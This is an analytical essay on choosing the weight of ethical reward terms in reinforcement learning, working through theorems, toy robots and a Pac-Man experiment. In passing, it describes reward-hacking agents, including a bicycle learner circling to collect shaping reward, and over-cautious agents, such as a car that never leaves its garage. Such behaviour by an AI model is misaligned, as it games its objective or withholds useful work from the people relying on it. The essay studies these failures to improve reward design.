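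Their second theorem states that, for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward has another non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The garden gate example shows why. As the policy moves from one route to the other through the mixtures, its value under any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either rank all the policies the same way or reverse every pair.

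The 2026 paper also gives another proof of the first theorem and extends it to errors in a learned model of the environment. On policy sets that contain an open set, two such models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An agent trained in a simulator can therefore prefer the wrong policy even with the right reward and weight.

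A single reversed pair may not matter in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a definition under which only rescaled copies of the true reward count as safe is clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", since a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, and suggest ignoring reversals that do little harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a similar idea to models of the environment, counting a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than a tolerance ε under both models.

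A tolerance of this kind gives a simple bound for weights. If w and w′ rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between their scores is positive at one weight and negative at the other, so the sizes of the two gaps add up to |w′ − w| times the difference in ethical value. Ethical values in the Civility Game span 12.4, so for an error of 0.1 in the weight, the gaps add up to at most 1.24 and the smaller one cannot exceed 0.62. In the lottery example, the gaps were 0.004 and 0.010. When values fill an area, even a small error in the weight reverses some pairs of policies, but only pairs that were nearly tied. This is a reason to apply the theorem mainly to large errors and wrong ethical terms, and to worry less about the second decimal place of w.

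### Ethical terms that deter nothing

Two different weights rank every random policy alike only in special cases, at least for single-step decisions such as a language model's answer to a prompt. For these decisions, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two rewards order all random policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which may vary with the situation but not with the action. For r + w·e and r + w′·e to meet this condition, either the task reward must change in fixed proportion to the ethical reward, as it does at the garden gate, or the ethical term must be the same whatever the agent does, in which case its weight makes no difference.

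Such a term is plainly useless in a single decision, but over many steps a term can look like a penalty and still add the same total to every policy. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up learning. Extra rewards for progress can guide an agent towards a distant goal but can also distract it. In a well-known early case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

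Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the agent for losing ground. Designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set it to zero for states where the episode ends. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. A short calculation shows that it leaves the entire ranking from a given start state unchanged. If the agent passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted total of the extra reward after T steps is

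[γ·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(T−1)·[γ·Φ(sT) − Φ(s(T−1))]

The term γ·Φ(s1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. These terms cancel, leaving γ^T·Φ(sT) − Φ(s0). If the episode has ended, Φ(sT) is zero. If it never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded, because there are finitely many states. Either way the total is −Φ(s0), whatever the agent did. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. If the start state is random, that amount is the average of −Φ(s0), which is also the same for every policy.

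Suppose the designers of the Civility Game drop both the penalty for throwing garbage and the reward for using the bin, and make a shaping term the whole ethical term. Its potential is −10 for every state between L's throwing the garbage at R and the end of the episode, and 0 for all others. Throwing the garbage on the first move brings an extra reward of 0.7 × (−10) − 0 = −7, which looks like a serious deterrent. But each of the next two moves brings 0.7 × (−10) + 10 = 3, and the fourth, which ends the episode, brings 10. The discounted total is

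−7 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.49 × 3 + 0.343 × 10 = 0

L recovers the whole penalty, and multiplying the ethical term by 1,000 also multiplies the amount it recovers by 1,000. All policies therefore have the same ethical value, so the denominator of the exchange ratio is zero and no weight can make L prefer a more civil policy.

This result depends on the rule about final states. If the designers kept the potential at −10 when L reached its goal, the last move would bring 3 instead of 10, and the total would be −2.4. The term would then deter L slightly, but it would no longer be potential-based shaping. By the formula above, the deterrent would also weaken as the episode got longer.

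Designers can still add potential-based shaping to a working ethical term to help the agent learn. It changes every policy's value by the same amount, so all the exchange ratios stay the same. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the converse of the 1999 result: any shaping term of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment. This doesn't guarantee that a given ethical term will deter anything in the designer's own environment. Designers can check by computing Ve for a policy that commits the violation and for one that doesn't.

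### Weights that are too small or too large

If the weight is too small, the agent breaks the rule or meets it only in part. A weight that was large enough can become too small when the task reward changes. Suppose someone raises L's reward for reaching its goal from 20 to 40. The Regimented policy's task value rises to 7.07 and the Ethical policy's to 3.95, so their exchange ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.30. With the old weight of 0.71, L no longer puts the garbage in the bin, even though the ethical term hasn't changed.

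Raising the weight far above what seems necessary protects against such changes but makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the ethical term. Suppose the delivery robot can also reach the door by a long detour that takes 15 more steps than crossing the flower bed. The detour has a task value of 10 × 0.9^15 ≈ 2.06 and never harms a plant. The path is also harmless, but a faulty sensor records a crushed plant there on 2% of trips, so its recorded ethical value is −0.02.

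| Route | V0 | Recorded Ve | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 3 | Score with w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | −490 |
| Take the path | 9 | −0.02 | 8.98 | 8.94 | −11 |
| Make the detour | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The robot takes the path when the weight is between about 2.1 and 347. Below that range it damages the flower bed, and above it the robot wastes time on a detour to avoid a harm that exists only in its sensor readings. Even designers who gave the plants strict priority would consider the detour a mistake.

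If the 2% risk is real, perhaps because a few stems hang over the path, the numbers stay the same, but whether the detour is right depends on the intended ordering. Designers who want to prevent all avoidable harm, however much task reward is lost, should welcome the detour and the large weight that produces it. Designers who value a plant at three task points should not, because the path causes an expected 0.06 points of damage and earns nearly 7 more task points than the detour. A weight of 1,000 misrepresents their priorities as badly as a weight of zero would in a garden where every shortcut crushed a plant.

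A very large weight can also make differences in task value hard to detect. Suppose L puts the garbage in the bin on the fifth move and then wanders forever. Its ethical value is 2.4, the same as under the Ethical policy, but its task value is −3.33 instead of 0.59. The gap in score is 3.92 at any weight. With a weight of 0.71, the scores are 2.29 and −1.63, which are easy to tell apart. With a weight of 1,000, they are about 2,400.6 and 2,396.7, and an agent whose estimates are off by 1% cannot tell whether reaching the goal is worthwhile. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that ensures ethical behaviour because they say it interferes least with the agent's learning. In the Civility Game that weight is just above 0.70, which leaves almost no margin if the task reward or R's routine changes.

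## The argument that eliminates unethical policies one at a time

When a problem has three known policies, a designer can find a sufficient weight by working out the exchange ratios. A designer who faces 10^60 policies can't list the ratios and needs another reason to believe that a sufficient weight exists. Theorem 1 of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) guarantees a finite one under one stated condition. The proof raises the weight until each unethical policy in turn can no longer be optimal.

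### The theorem and its premises

The theorem splits a policy's ethical value into two parts. Call the expected discounted total of penalties for violations the norm value, VN, and the expected discounted total of rewards for praiseworthy acts the praise value, VP, so that Ve = VN + VP. A policy π is ethical if it attains the highest possible figure on both:

VN(π) = max VN and VP(π) = max VP

where each maximum runs over all policies. An ethical-optimal policy is one with the highest task value among the ethical policies. Any policy that misses either maximum counts as unethical, even if it breaks no rule and merely earns less praise than it could.

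The ethical embedding problem is to find positive weights for the task, the norms and the praise such that every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical-optimal. The condition must hold for every such policy because, if an ethical and an unethical policy tied for the highest score, training could produce either.

By Theorem 1, any finite problem with at least one ethical policy has a solution in which norms and praise share a single weight w. The conference paper gives a short sketch of the proof, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a fuller one in their workshop version. The argument needs six premises, not all of which they state:

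1. At least one ethical policy exists.
2. Every unethical policy has a positive ethical shortfall in some state.
3. An unethical policy's advantage in task value over an ethical policy is finite.
4. There are finitely many deterministic policies.
5. Once an unethical policy scores below an ethical one in a state where it falls short, it stays below as w rises.
6. At every weight, some deterministic policy is optimal.

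Suppose that at the current weight an unethical deterministic policy has the highest score. Raising w increases the penalty for its ethical shortfall until an ethical policy scores higher. The unethical policy will also score lower than that ethical policy at every larger weight, so the designers can move on to the next unethical policy and raise w again if necessary. The process ends because there are finitely many deterministic policies. Some deterministic policy must still be optimal at the final weight, and it must be ethical because all the unethical ones have been eliminated.

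### A threshold for each policy

To turn this into a formula, we fix an ethical-optimal policy π* to compare the others with. One exists if any ethical policy does. To construct it, we keep only the actions in each state that attain the best ethical value, then maximise task value over those actions. This is an ordinary decision problem with one reward, so some deterministic policy is best from every state.

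Now take an unethical deterministic policy ρ and a state s in which it falls short. Write A for its task advantage and d for its ethical shortfall, both measured from s:

A = V0(ρ, s) − V0(π*, s)

d = Ve(π*, s) − Ve(ρ, s)

The score of π* minus the score of ρ is w·d − A, which is positive exactly when w > A/d. This threshold is the exchange ratio of the two policies. If ρ has no task advantage, the threshold is zero or negative, so ρ scores lower than π* at every positive weight.

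Let W be the largest of these thresholds over all unethical deterministic policies and all states where they fall short, or zero if none is positive. Any weight above W is sufficient.

Suppose the delivery robot starts at the front gate half the time and at a side gate the other half. Crossing the flower bed from either gate has a task value of 10 and an ethical value of −0.5. Taking the path adds one step from the front gate, giving a task value of 9, and four steps from the side gate, giving 10 × 0.9^4 ≈ 6.56. The table averages the values over the two gates.

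| From the front gate | From the side gate | V0 | Ve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Bed | 10 | −0.5 | 4.44 |
| Path | Bed | 9.5 | −0.25 | 6.88 |
| Bed | Path | 8.28 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Path | Path | 7.78 | 0 | (ethical-optimal) |

Eliminating the policy of crossing the flower bed only from the side gate takes a higher weight than eliminating the most harmful policy, which crosses it from both gates. Crossing only from the side gate does half the harm but keeps most of the time saved. Designers who tested only the most harmful policy might choose a weight of 5. The robot would then take the path from the front gate and cross the flowers from the side gate, because that policy would score 8.25 and the ethical-optimal policy 7.78.

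Taking the maximum over states prevents a similar mistake. The threshold is 2 from the front gate but 6.88 from the side gate, so a weight chosen for the front gate alone could be too low. The conference paper requires the ethical-optimal policy to maximise the weighted sum from every state, while the workshop version solves the inequalities only for the initial states. Checking only the initial states is enough if the list of them is complete, because a policy that maximises the weighted sum from the start also maximises it from every state it later visits. If someone later starts the robot at a third gate, only the conference paper's condition still gives a guarantee.

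W is also the lowest limit that works. At any weight below W, some unethical policy beats π* from some state, and at W the two tie. The weight must therefore exceed W, so there is no smallest sufficient weight.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) proves the same limit in a different way, giving the task a weight of 1 − w and the ethical term a weight of w. The ethical-optimal policy's lead over an unethical policy with more task value is then linear in w. It is negative at w = 0, where only the task counts, and positive at w = 1, where only ethics counts, so it crosses zero in between. For the robot that crosses only from the side gate, the crossing is at about 0.873, and the ratio of the two weights, 0.873/0.127, is again roughly 6.88. The proof then uses the unethical policy with the largest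 crossing point, so it also requires that a largest one exists.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Emery Neufeld proves that multiplying every penalty by the same positive number leaves the ethical policies unchanged, and concludes that the penalty's magnitude is irrelevant. This conclusion holds only if designers recompute the weight after rescaling, because each threshold is a ratio of task reward to the ethical term and changes with that term's units.

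### Extending the result to stochastic policies

The published proofs compare only deterministic policies, but their conclusion covers every optimal policy. The workshop version justifies this by the policy improvement theorem, a standard result implying that deterministic policies can reach the optimum. The theorem does not rule out an unethical stochastic policy that is also optimal.

One more step closes the gap. From a given start state, the values of a stochastic policy are a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies, a fact that Rodriguez-Soto notes in the 2026 paper. Suppose the average gives shares p1, p2 and so on to the deterministic policies ρ1, ρ2 and so on. The stochastic policy then scores below π* by

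p1·[score(π*) − score(ρ1)] + p2·[score(π*) − score(ρ2)] + …

When w exceeds W, no bracket is negative. If a policy has a lower ethical value than π* from the start state, its bracket is positive by the choice of W. If it has the same ethical value but a lower task value, the ethical terms cancel and the bracket equals the difference in task value, which is positive at any weight. A bracket is zero only when the policy matches π* in both values. A stochastic policy can therefore match the score of π* only by averaging policies with those same values, so it has them too. The elimination thus covers stochastic policies as well, and every policy that remains is ethical-optimal, not merely ethical.

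Random mixtures do no harm here, although they made a full lexicographic order impossible in the three-action example. If a robot follows the ethical-optimal policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise crosses the bed from the side gate only, its shortfall is 0.00025. But its task advantage has shrunk in the same proportion, to about 0.0017, so their ratio is still 6.88. The full order failed because it also compares mixtures with policies other than the best one, and in those comparisons the shortfall can shrink while the task advantage does not.

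The argument also covers policies that use memory. A policy that maximises a sum of values with positive weights can't be improved on one value without a loss on another. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) reports a proof that policies without memory can attain all the values attained by policies with this property.

### When norms and praise conflict

The premise that an ethical policy exists is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose a robot earns 10 points of praise for watering each of two wilting plants, but can water them only by driving over a rose bush, which brings a 10-point penalty for breaking a norm. It could also leave the roses and the wilting plants alone. The two policies have the same task value, and the figures ignore discounting.

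| Policy | VN | VP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plants alone | 0 | 0 | V0 |
| Drive over the roses and water the plants | −10 | 20 | V0 + 10w |

The violator scores higher at every positive weight, and raising the weight widens the gap. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because neither policy is ethical under the definition. One has the best norm value and the other has the best praise value, but no policy has both. However, the algorithm that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues build on the theorem identifies ethical-optimal policies by their highest total of norm and praise. If someone applied it to this problem without first checking the condition, it would identify the violator as ethical-optimal.

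The proof fails here because an unethical policy attains the highest combined total. The second premise therefore depends on the first. If one policy maximizes both the task reward and the ethical term, the highest possible total is the sum of the two maxima, and every unethical policy falls below it.

This also suggests a way to test the condition. Designers can solve three ordinary problems, one for the norm reward, one for the praise reward and one for their sum. An ethical policy exists exactly when

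max (VN + VP) = max VN + max VP

from every state. In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 20, so the condition fails.

Separate weights for norms and praise, wN and wP, would repair the example, but the theorem allows only a single weight. With separate weights, leaving the plants alone wins whenever 10·wN > 20·wP, so the norm weight must be more than twice the praise weight. With a third wilting plant, it would have to be more than three times the praise weight.

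Whether the violating policy should win depends on the intended ordering. If the designers meant the figures as amounts of harm and good on a common scale, the robot is right to water the plants. But the philosophy in the 2022 paper suggests a different ordering. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe norms as the minimum that morality requires and praiseworthy acts as ideals that go beyond duty, yet they add the two rewards with equal weight because they consider them equally important. If duties come first, no amount of praise should make up for breaking one.

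The rules for writing rewards stop a prohibited action from earning praise that offsets its own penalty, because an action that a norm prohibits must have a negative evaluation and only positive evaluations earn praise. But the rules don't stop later actions from offsetting that penalty. Each broken norm carries a penalty of 1 and a praiseworthy act can earn up to 1, so a violation followed by two praiseworthy acts can have a positive total even with a discount factor of 0.7: −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19.

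The condition can also fail harmlessly. Suppose the robot can water a single plant one step after the start if it drives over the roses, or two steps after the start if it goes round them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the praise is worth 9 for the violator and 8.1 for the careful robot. Again, no policy has both the best norm value and the best praise value. But the two values add up to −1 for the violator and 8.1 for the careful robot, so a large enough weight still makes the robot go round the roses. The existence of an ethical policy, as defined, is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion about norms, but designers can sometimes get a robot that obeys the norms without one.

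### "Ought implies can"

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend the condition with the maxim that "ought implies can": if we want an agent to behave ethically, it must be able to. The maxim is a reasonable limit on blame, since a robot isn't at fault for failing to attain two maxima that no policy can attain together. But this shows only that the designers' standard doesn't suit the environment. The maxim gives no reason to expect that the standard is attainable, and it doesn't determine what the robot should do when it isn't.

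The maxim also fits poorly with the praise half of the definition. It concerns obligations, but the definition labels a policy unethical for earning less than the maximum praise, even though the 2022 paper takes acts beyond the call of duty to be good but not obligatory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that their notion of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive and ask readers to treat it as a requirement for the guarantee. That is reasonable for a mathematical assumption, but it weakens the appeal to ordinary moral language.

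Definitions that look almost identical come apart when some violation is unavoidable.

| Source | What an ethical policy must attain | If every policy breaks a norm |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 papers | The best attainable norm value and praise value | The policy with the smallest penalty is ethical if it also has the best praise value |
| The 2022 paper | A norm value of exactly 0 and the best praise value | No policy is ethical |
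| Neufeld | The best attainable value of a single penalty term | The policy with the smallest penalty is ethical |

With a single penalty term, a finite problem always has a best policy, so the existence condition holds and "ethical" means only "least penalised". If a fallen tree blocks the path and every route to the door crosses the flower bed, the robot that crushes the fewest plants counts as ethical, although no robot could under the 2022 definition.

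The 2022 paper follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in setting true moral dilemmas aside. The argument is that when there are good reasons for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This may be acceptable for evenly balanced dilemmas, but many forced choices are between a minor wrong and a serious one, such as breaking a trivial promise or breaking someone's leg. The paper's reward rules penalise each violation by the same amount, so those two options have the same norm value.

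*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses a logic in which one norm can override another. For example, a driver may not exceed the speed limit, but ought to speed if a dying child in the car needs a hospital. The program records no violation when the driver speeds for this reason, so a policy with no penalty still exists. Neufeld considers this right when the conflict arises through no fault of the agent. But if the agent's own choices caused the conflict, the lack of any penalty gives it no reason to avoid such situations.

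Neufeld identifies a harder problem with duties that apply only after another duty has failed. Suppose the robot must keep off the flower bed but, if it does enter, must drive slowly. The logic prohibits every action other than keeping off, so slow and fast crossings receive the same penalty. If the tree blocks the path, both crossings have the best attainable ethical value, and the faster one wins at every weight w because it has more task value. Neufeld suggests graded penalties for such cases, which would give the fast crossing a lower ethical value than the slow one.

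### The other premises

The task advantage of an unethical policy is finite if rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, two policies can differ by at most r_max − r_min at each step, so their task values differ by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). Neufeld and the 2022 paper also allow γ = 1, where this bound fails. If one violation then earned the robot an extra point at every later step forever, no finite penalty could offset it. The advantage is still finite when γ = 1 if episodes end within a fixed number of steps.

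The thresholds have a maximum if there are finitely many deterministic policies. But a robot that can choose any speed within a range has infinitely many policies, and their thresholds may grow without bound even though each threshold is finite.

The premise that a beaten policy keeps losing as the weight rises holds only when the policy that beat it has higher ethical value. At a weight of 1, the robot that crosses the bed from both gates scores 9.5 and the one that crosses only from the side gate scores 9.25, but the second robot overtakes the first at a weight of 2. Losing to another unethical policy therefore doesn't eliminate a policy for good. A loss to π* does eliminate it, because the lead of π* is w·d − A, which grows with w since d is positive.

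The argument also requires the ethical term to stay fixed throughout training, so it does not cover Wu and Lin's shaping reward. If there are several weights and they rise at different rates, an eliminated policy can return. This matters for extensions to several moral values, such as *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues.

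Finally, the premise that some deterministic policy is optimal assumes that the agent can observe the state. For example, a robot without memory might have to turn left at one corner and right at another but be unable to tell the corners apart. If it always turns the same way, it may get stuck, but if it chooses at random, it will eventually get through. The best policy is then stochastic, so eliminating the unethical deterministic policies doesn't show whether the best policy is ethical.

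### The winner and the rest of the ranking

A sufficient weight may still leave the losing policies in the wrong order, as happened with the wandering policy in the Civility Game. The same happens if the delivery robot can also stay put, which has a task value and an ethical value of 0. With a weight of 7, staying put scores 0, below the 7.75 for crossing the bed only from the side gate.

To rank all the deterministic policies lexicographically, the weight must exceed the largest exchange ratio among all pairs, not just those that include π*:

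w > max [V0(a) − V0(b)] / [Ve(b) − Ve(a)]

where the maximum runs over every pair in which b has the higher ethical value. Policies with equal ethical values need no attention, since their task values already order them. With three options at each gate, the robot has nine deterministic policies and 36 pairs. The largest ratio is 9.5/0.25 = 38, for the pair just described. A weight above 6.88 therefore picks the right winner, but only a weight above 38 ranks all nine policies as intended.

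The difference matters if training stops short of the optimum. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the guarantee for an agent that learns a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. But at a weight of 7, the ethical-optimal robot scores 7.78, only 0.03 more than the robot that drives through the flowers every time it starts at the side gate. An algorithm that stops within 0.05 of the best score could return either policy. At a weight of 40, the gap between their scores is about 8.3.

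The theorem also doesn't prevent violations during training. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the agent can still break norms and receives a penalty when it does. Their guarantee applies to the final policy, provided the learning algorithm finds the optimum.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* shows that a trained agent can fall short of that result. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games of a miniature Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earned 200 points but broke a norm, then tested them over 1,000 games. An agent without an ethical term ate 0.851 ghosts per game. An agent with a weighted penalty ate 0.142, won 82.0% of its games and averaged 433.74 points. A method that applies the lexicographic order directly produced identical figures.

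When Neufeld added a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves during the test games, the agent with the weighted penalty ate only 0.001 ghosts per game, won 86.3% and averaged 448.23 points. So there was a policy that did better than the learned one at both the task and avoiding violations. No positive weight can make a policy optimal if another policy has both a higher task value and a higher ethical value. Unless discounting reverses one of these two differences, the remaining violations came from incomplete learning, and a larger weight alone would not have made the learned policy optimal.

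## Rare violations, continuous choices and imperfect learning

In a finite problem with an ethical policy, a sufficient weight always exists, but it can be far too large to train with. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, there may be no sufficient weight.

### Rare and delayed violations

Suppose a shortcut gains the delivery robot 1 task point but has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule, which incurs a penalty of 1. The task advantage is 1 and the ethical shortfall is 0.000001, so the robot avoids the shortcut only if the weight exceeds 1,000,000. If the chance is one in ten million, the weight must exceed 10,000,000.

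Designers can't find this threshold by testing alone. A million trips without a violation would suggest that the chance of one is below about three in a million. But a smaller chance requires a larger weight, so designers need to know how small the chance could be, and they can't learn that from trips without violations, however many they run.

An agent that learns from experience has the same difficulty. With a weight of 2,000,000, the expected penalty for the shortcut is 2 points, twice the gain. But an agent that tries the shortcut 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a violation and so learning that the shortcut carries no penalty, whatever the weight. If it sees exactly one violation, the average penalty in its experience is 20 points per trip, ten times the expected penalty.

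Discounting can make a delayed but certain violation count as little as a rare one. Suppose the shortcut always kills a plant, but only t steps later. The ethical shortfall is then γ^t, and the threshold is 1/γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 194 for a delay of 50 steps and about 37,600 for a delay of 100. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) finds the same exponential growth in deterministic systems with failure states that a controller should never enter. In some of these systems, failure becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. The paper proves that if this delay has an upper limit T, a finite penalty is enough to make every optimal controller avoid failure whenever it can. Its formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T. For delayed harm, raising the discount factor may therefore help more than raising the weight. With γ = 0.99, the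 threshold for a delay of 100 steps is only 2.7.

Even when designers can find a sufficient weight for a rare violation, they may not want to use it. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so if the garage is perfectly safe, the car never leaves it. If a trip is worth 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision with a penalty of 1, any weight above 10 million keeps the car in the garage. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) reports similar behaviour in a simulated merchant that had to cross a dangerous area to reach the market. When the only norm was to stay out of dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran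 out.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended ordering, as with the delivery robot's long detour. Designers who object to the parked car would accept a small enough risk for a useful trip, and a moderate weight represents that preference better than a sufficient one.

### Choices on a continuous scale

Now suppose the robot can choose how far to cut across the corner of the flower bed, from x = 0 (staying on the path) to x = 1 (driving straight across). Its task gain is x. Grazing the edge does very little damage, so the harm is x². The score, relative to staying on the path, is

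x − w·x²

The slope of this score is 1 − 2wx, which is zero at x = 1/(2w). For any weight above ½, the best choice is x = 1/(2w), which is above zero however large the weight is. If the harm is x instead of x², the score is (1 − w)·x, and any weight above 1 makes x = 0 the best choice.

| Weight | Best x if harm is x² | Resulting harm | Best x if harm is x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
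| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0 |

The two cases differ in their exchange ratios. Compared with staying on the path, cutting the corner by x has a ratio of x/x² = 1/x in the first case, which grows without limit as x shrinks. In the second case, the ratio is x/x = 1 for every x. The proof that eliminates unethical policies one at a time fails in the first case because there are infinitely many of them and their thresholds have no maximum. If the robot could only choose x in steps of 0.01, a weight above 100 would be enough. With steps of 0.001, the weight would have to exceed 1,000.

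Optimisation theory has a name for the distinction. A common way to solve a problem with a constraint is to drop the constraint and subtract a penalty for violating it. The penalty is exact if some finite coefficient gives the same solutions as the constraint. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which compares methods for training safe self-driving cars, states the standard theorem. Minimising f(x) subject to the constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0 has the same solutions as minimising

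f(x) + κ·Σ max{0, g_i(x)}

if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best attainable result improves as the constraint is loosened.

As stated, the theorem is slightly wrong, because κ must be strictly larger than the multiplier. When gain and harm are both x, the multiplier is 1, and if κ is also 1, every x from 0 to 1 has the same score. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applies exact penalties to reinforcement learning, contains the same error.

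The robot's two cases differ in how steeply task gain rises as harm increases from zero. Let G(h) be the highest task gain available to a robot that does at most h harm. If harm is x, then G(h) = h, which has a slope of 1 at zero. If harm is x², then G(h) = √h, which is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite penalty weight can prevent all harm. In a finite problem, the attainable pairs of task value and ethical value form a polygon whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Because the polygon's edges are straight, the slope at zero is finite and a sufficient weight exists.

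*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that a squared penalty would need an infinitely large coefficient. The weighted sum V0 + w·Ve doesn't square anything, but squaring can enter through the ethical term itself, as it does when the harm is x². Designers have at least two ways round this:

- They can charge a fixed penalty of 1 whenever x is above zero. Any weight above 1 then keeps the robot on the path. But grazing the edge now costs as much as flattening the whole bed, and the penalty gives a learning algorithm no hint that a smaller x is better.
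- They can tolerate a little harm and penalise only the excess. If they allow harm of 0.0001, the robot may cut the corner by 0.01. The slope of √h there is 50, so any weight above 50 keeps the harm within the allowance. In problems with many steps, however, the excess of an expected total over a limit isn't a sum of step-by-step rewards.

The second remedy works because it leaves some room below the limit, which proofs in safe reinforcement learning often assume. For example, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy as one that attains the best possible ethical value, so no policy can satisfy that requirement with a margin.

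### A bound on the ethical shortfall

Even when no weight is sufficient, a large weight limits how much harm an optimal policy can do. Let π* be an ethical-optimal policy, and let D be the largest task advantage that any policy has over it. Suppose training finds a policy π whose score is within ε of the best. Since the best score is at least as high as the score of π*,

V0(π) + w·Ve(π) ≥ V0(π*) + w·Ve(π*) − ε

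Moving the ethical values to one side and the task values to the other gives

w·[Ve(π*) − Ve(π)] ≤ V0(π) − V0(π*) + ε ≤ D + ε

so that

ethical shortfall of π ≤ (D + ε)/w

The argument doesn't depend on the number of policies, so it holds for continuous choices, random policies and policies with memory. It requires only that an ethical-optimal policy exists and that D is finite. The first inequality also shows that the task value of π is at most ε below that of π*, because the ethical shortfall can't be negative.

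For the robot that cuts corners, D is 1, so at a weight of 100 an optimal policy does at most 0.01 of harm. The actual figure is 0.000025. For the shortcut with a one-in-a-million risk, a weight of 1,000 is far too small to stop the robot, but the bound still limits expected harm to 0.001. To use the bound to guarantee a shortfall below a chosen level δ, designers need a weight above (D + ε)/δ.

The bound also gives a sufficient weight when there is a smallest positive shortfall m. If w exceeds (D + ε)/m, a policy within ε of the best score can't have a shortfall as large as m, so it must have none. For the delivery robot that starts at either of two gates, the largest task advantage is 2.22, and every unethical deterministic policy has a shortfall of at least 0.25. With a training error of 0.05, a weight above about 9.1 ensures that any deterministic policy that training returns is ethical.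 At the weight of 7 used earlier, the same error could leave the robot driving through the flowers from the side gate. A rare violation makes m tiny and the sufficient weight very large, while a continuous choice can leave no smallest positive shortfall, in which case the bound gives no sufficient weight.

The bound applies to the discounted expected total, so it allows some serious violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation certain to happen at step 66 adds less than 0.001 to the shortfall. Designers who care equally about early and late violations should count them without a discount when testing the trained agent.

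### What very large weights do to training

If training were perfect, ε would be zero, and designers who put ethics strictly first could choose an enormous weight. But the error often grows with the weight. Suppose an algorithm's scores are off by 0.01·w, because the penalties dominate them. The bound becomes

(D + 0.01·w)/w = D/w + 0.01

and it never falls below 0.01, however large the weight.

Many algorithms estimate from a sample of episodes how to change the policy to raise its score. Multiplying the penalty by w also multiplies the sampling error in the penalty's part of the estimate by w. Belouadah and colleagues argue that exact penalties can amplify errors in this way because they rely on large coefficients. They also say that penalty methods need careful tuning, without which agents either keep breaking the constraint or are too cautious.

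Their experiments show both problems. They compared their own algorithm, CSPO, with eleven others on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 per episode. IPO, which uses a logarithmic penalty, exceeded the limit on eight of the nine. EPO, which adapts its penalty during training, stayed well under the limit on the five tasks that involved walking, running or swimming, with costs between 10.9 and 19.2, but it earned less reward than CSPO on four of them. These algorithms differ in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of a large weight.

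Massiani and colleagues prove that penalties above their threshold never change which controllers are optimal, but warn that a very large penalty can make an agent explore poorly and make the problem numerically unstable. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. They also cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods satisfied the constraints and did better than an algorithm built specifically for constrained problems, so large penalties can work well in practice.

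### Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment

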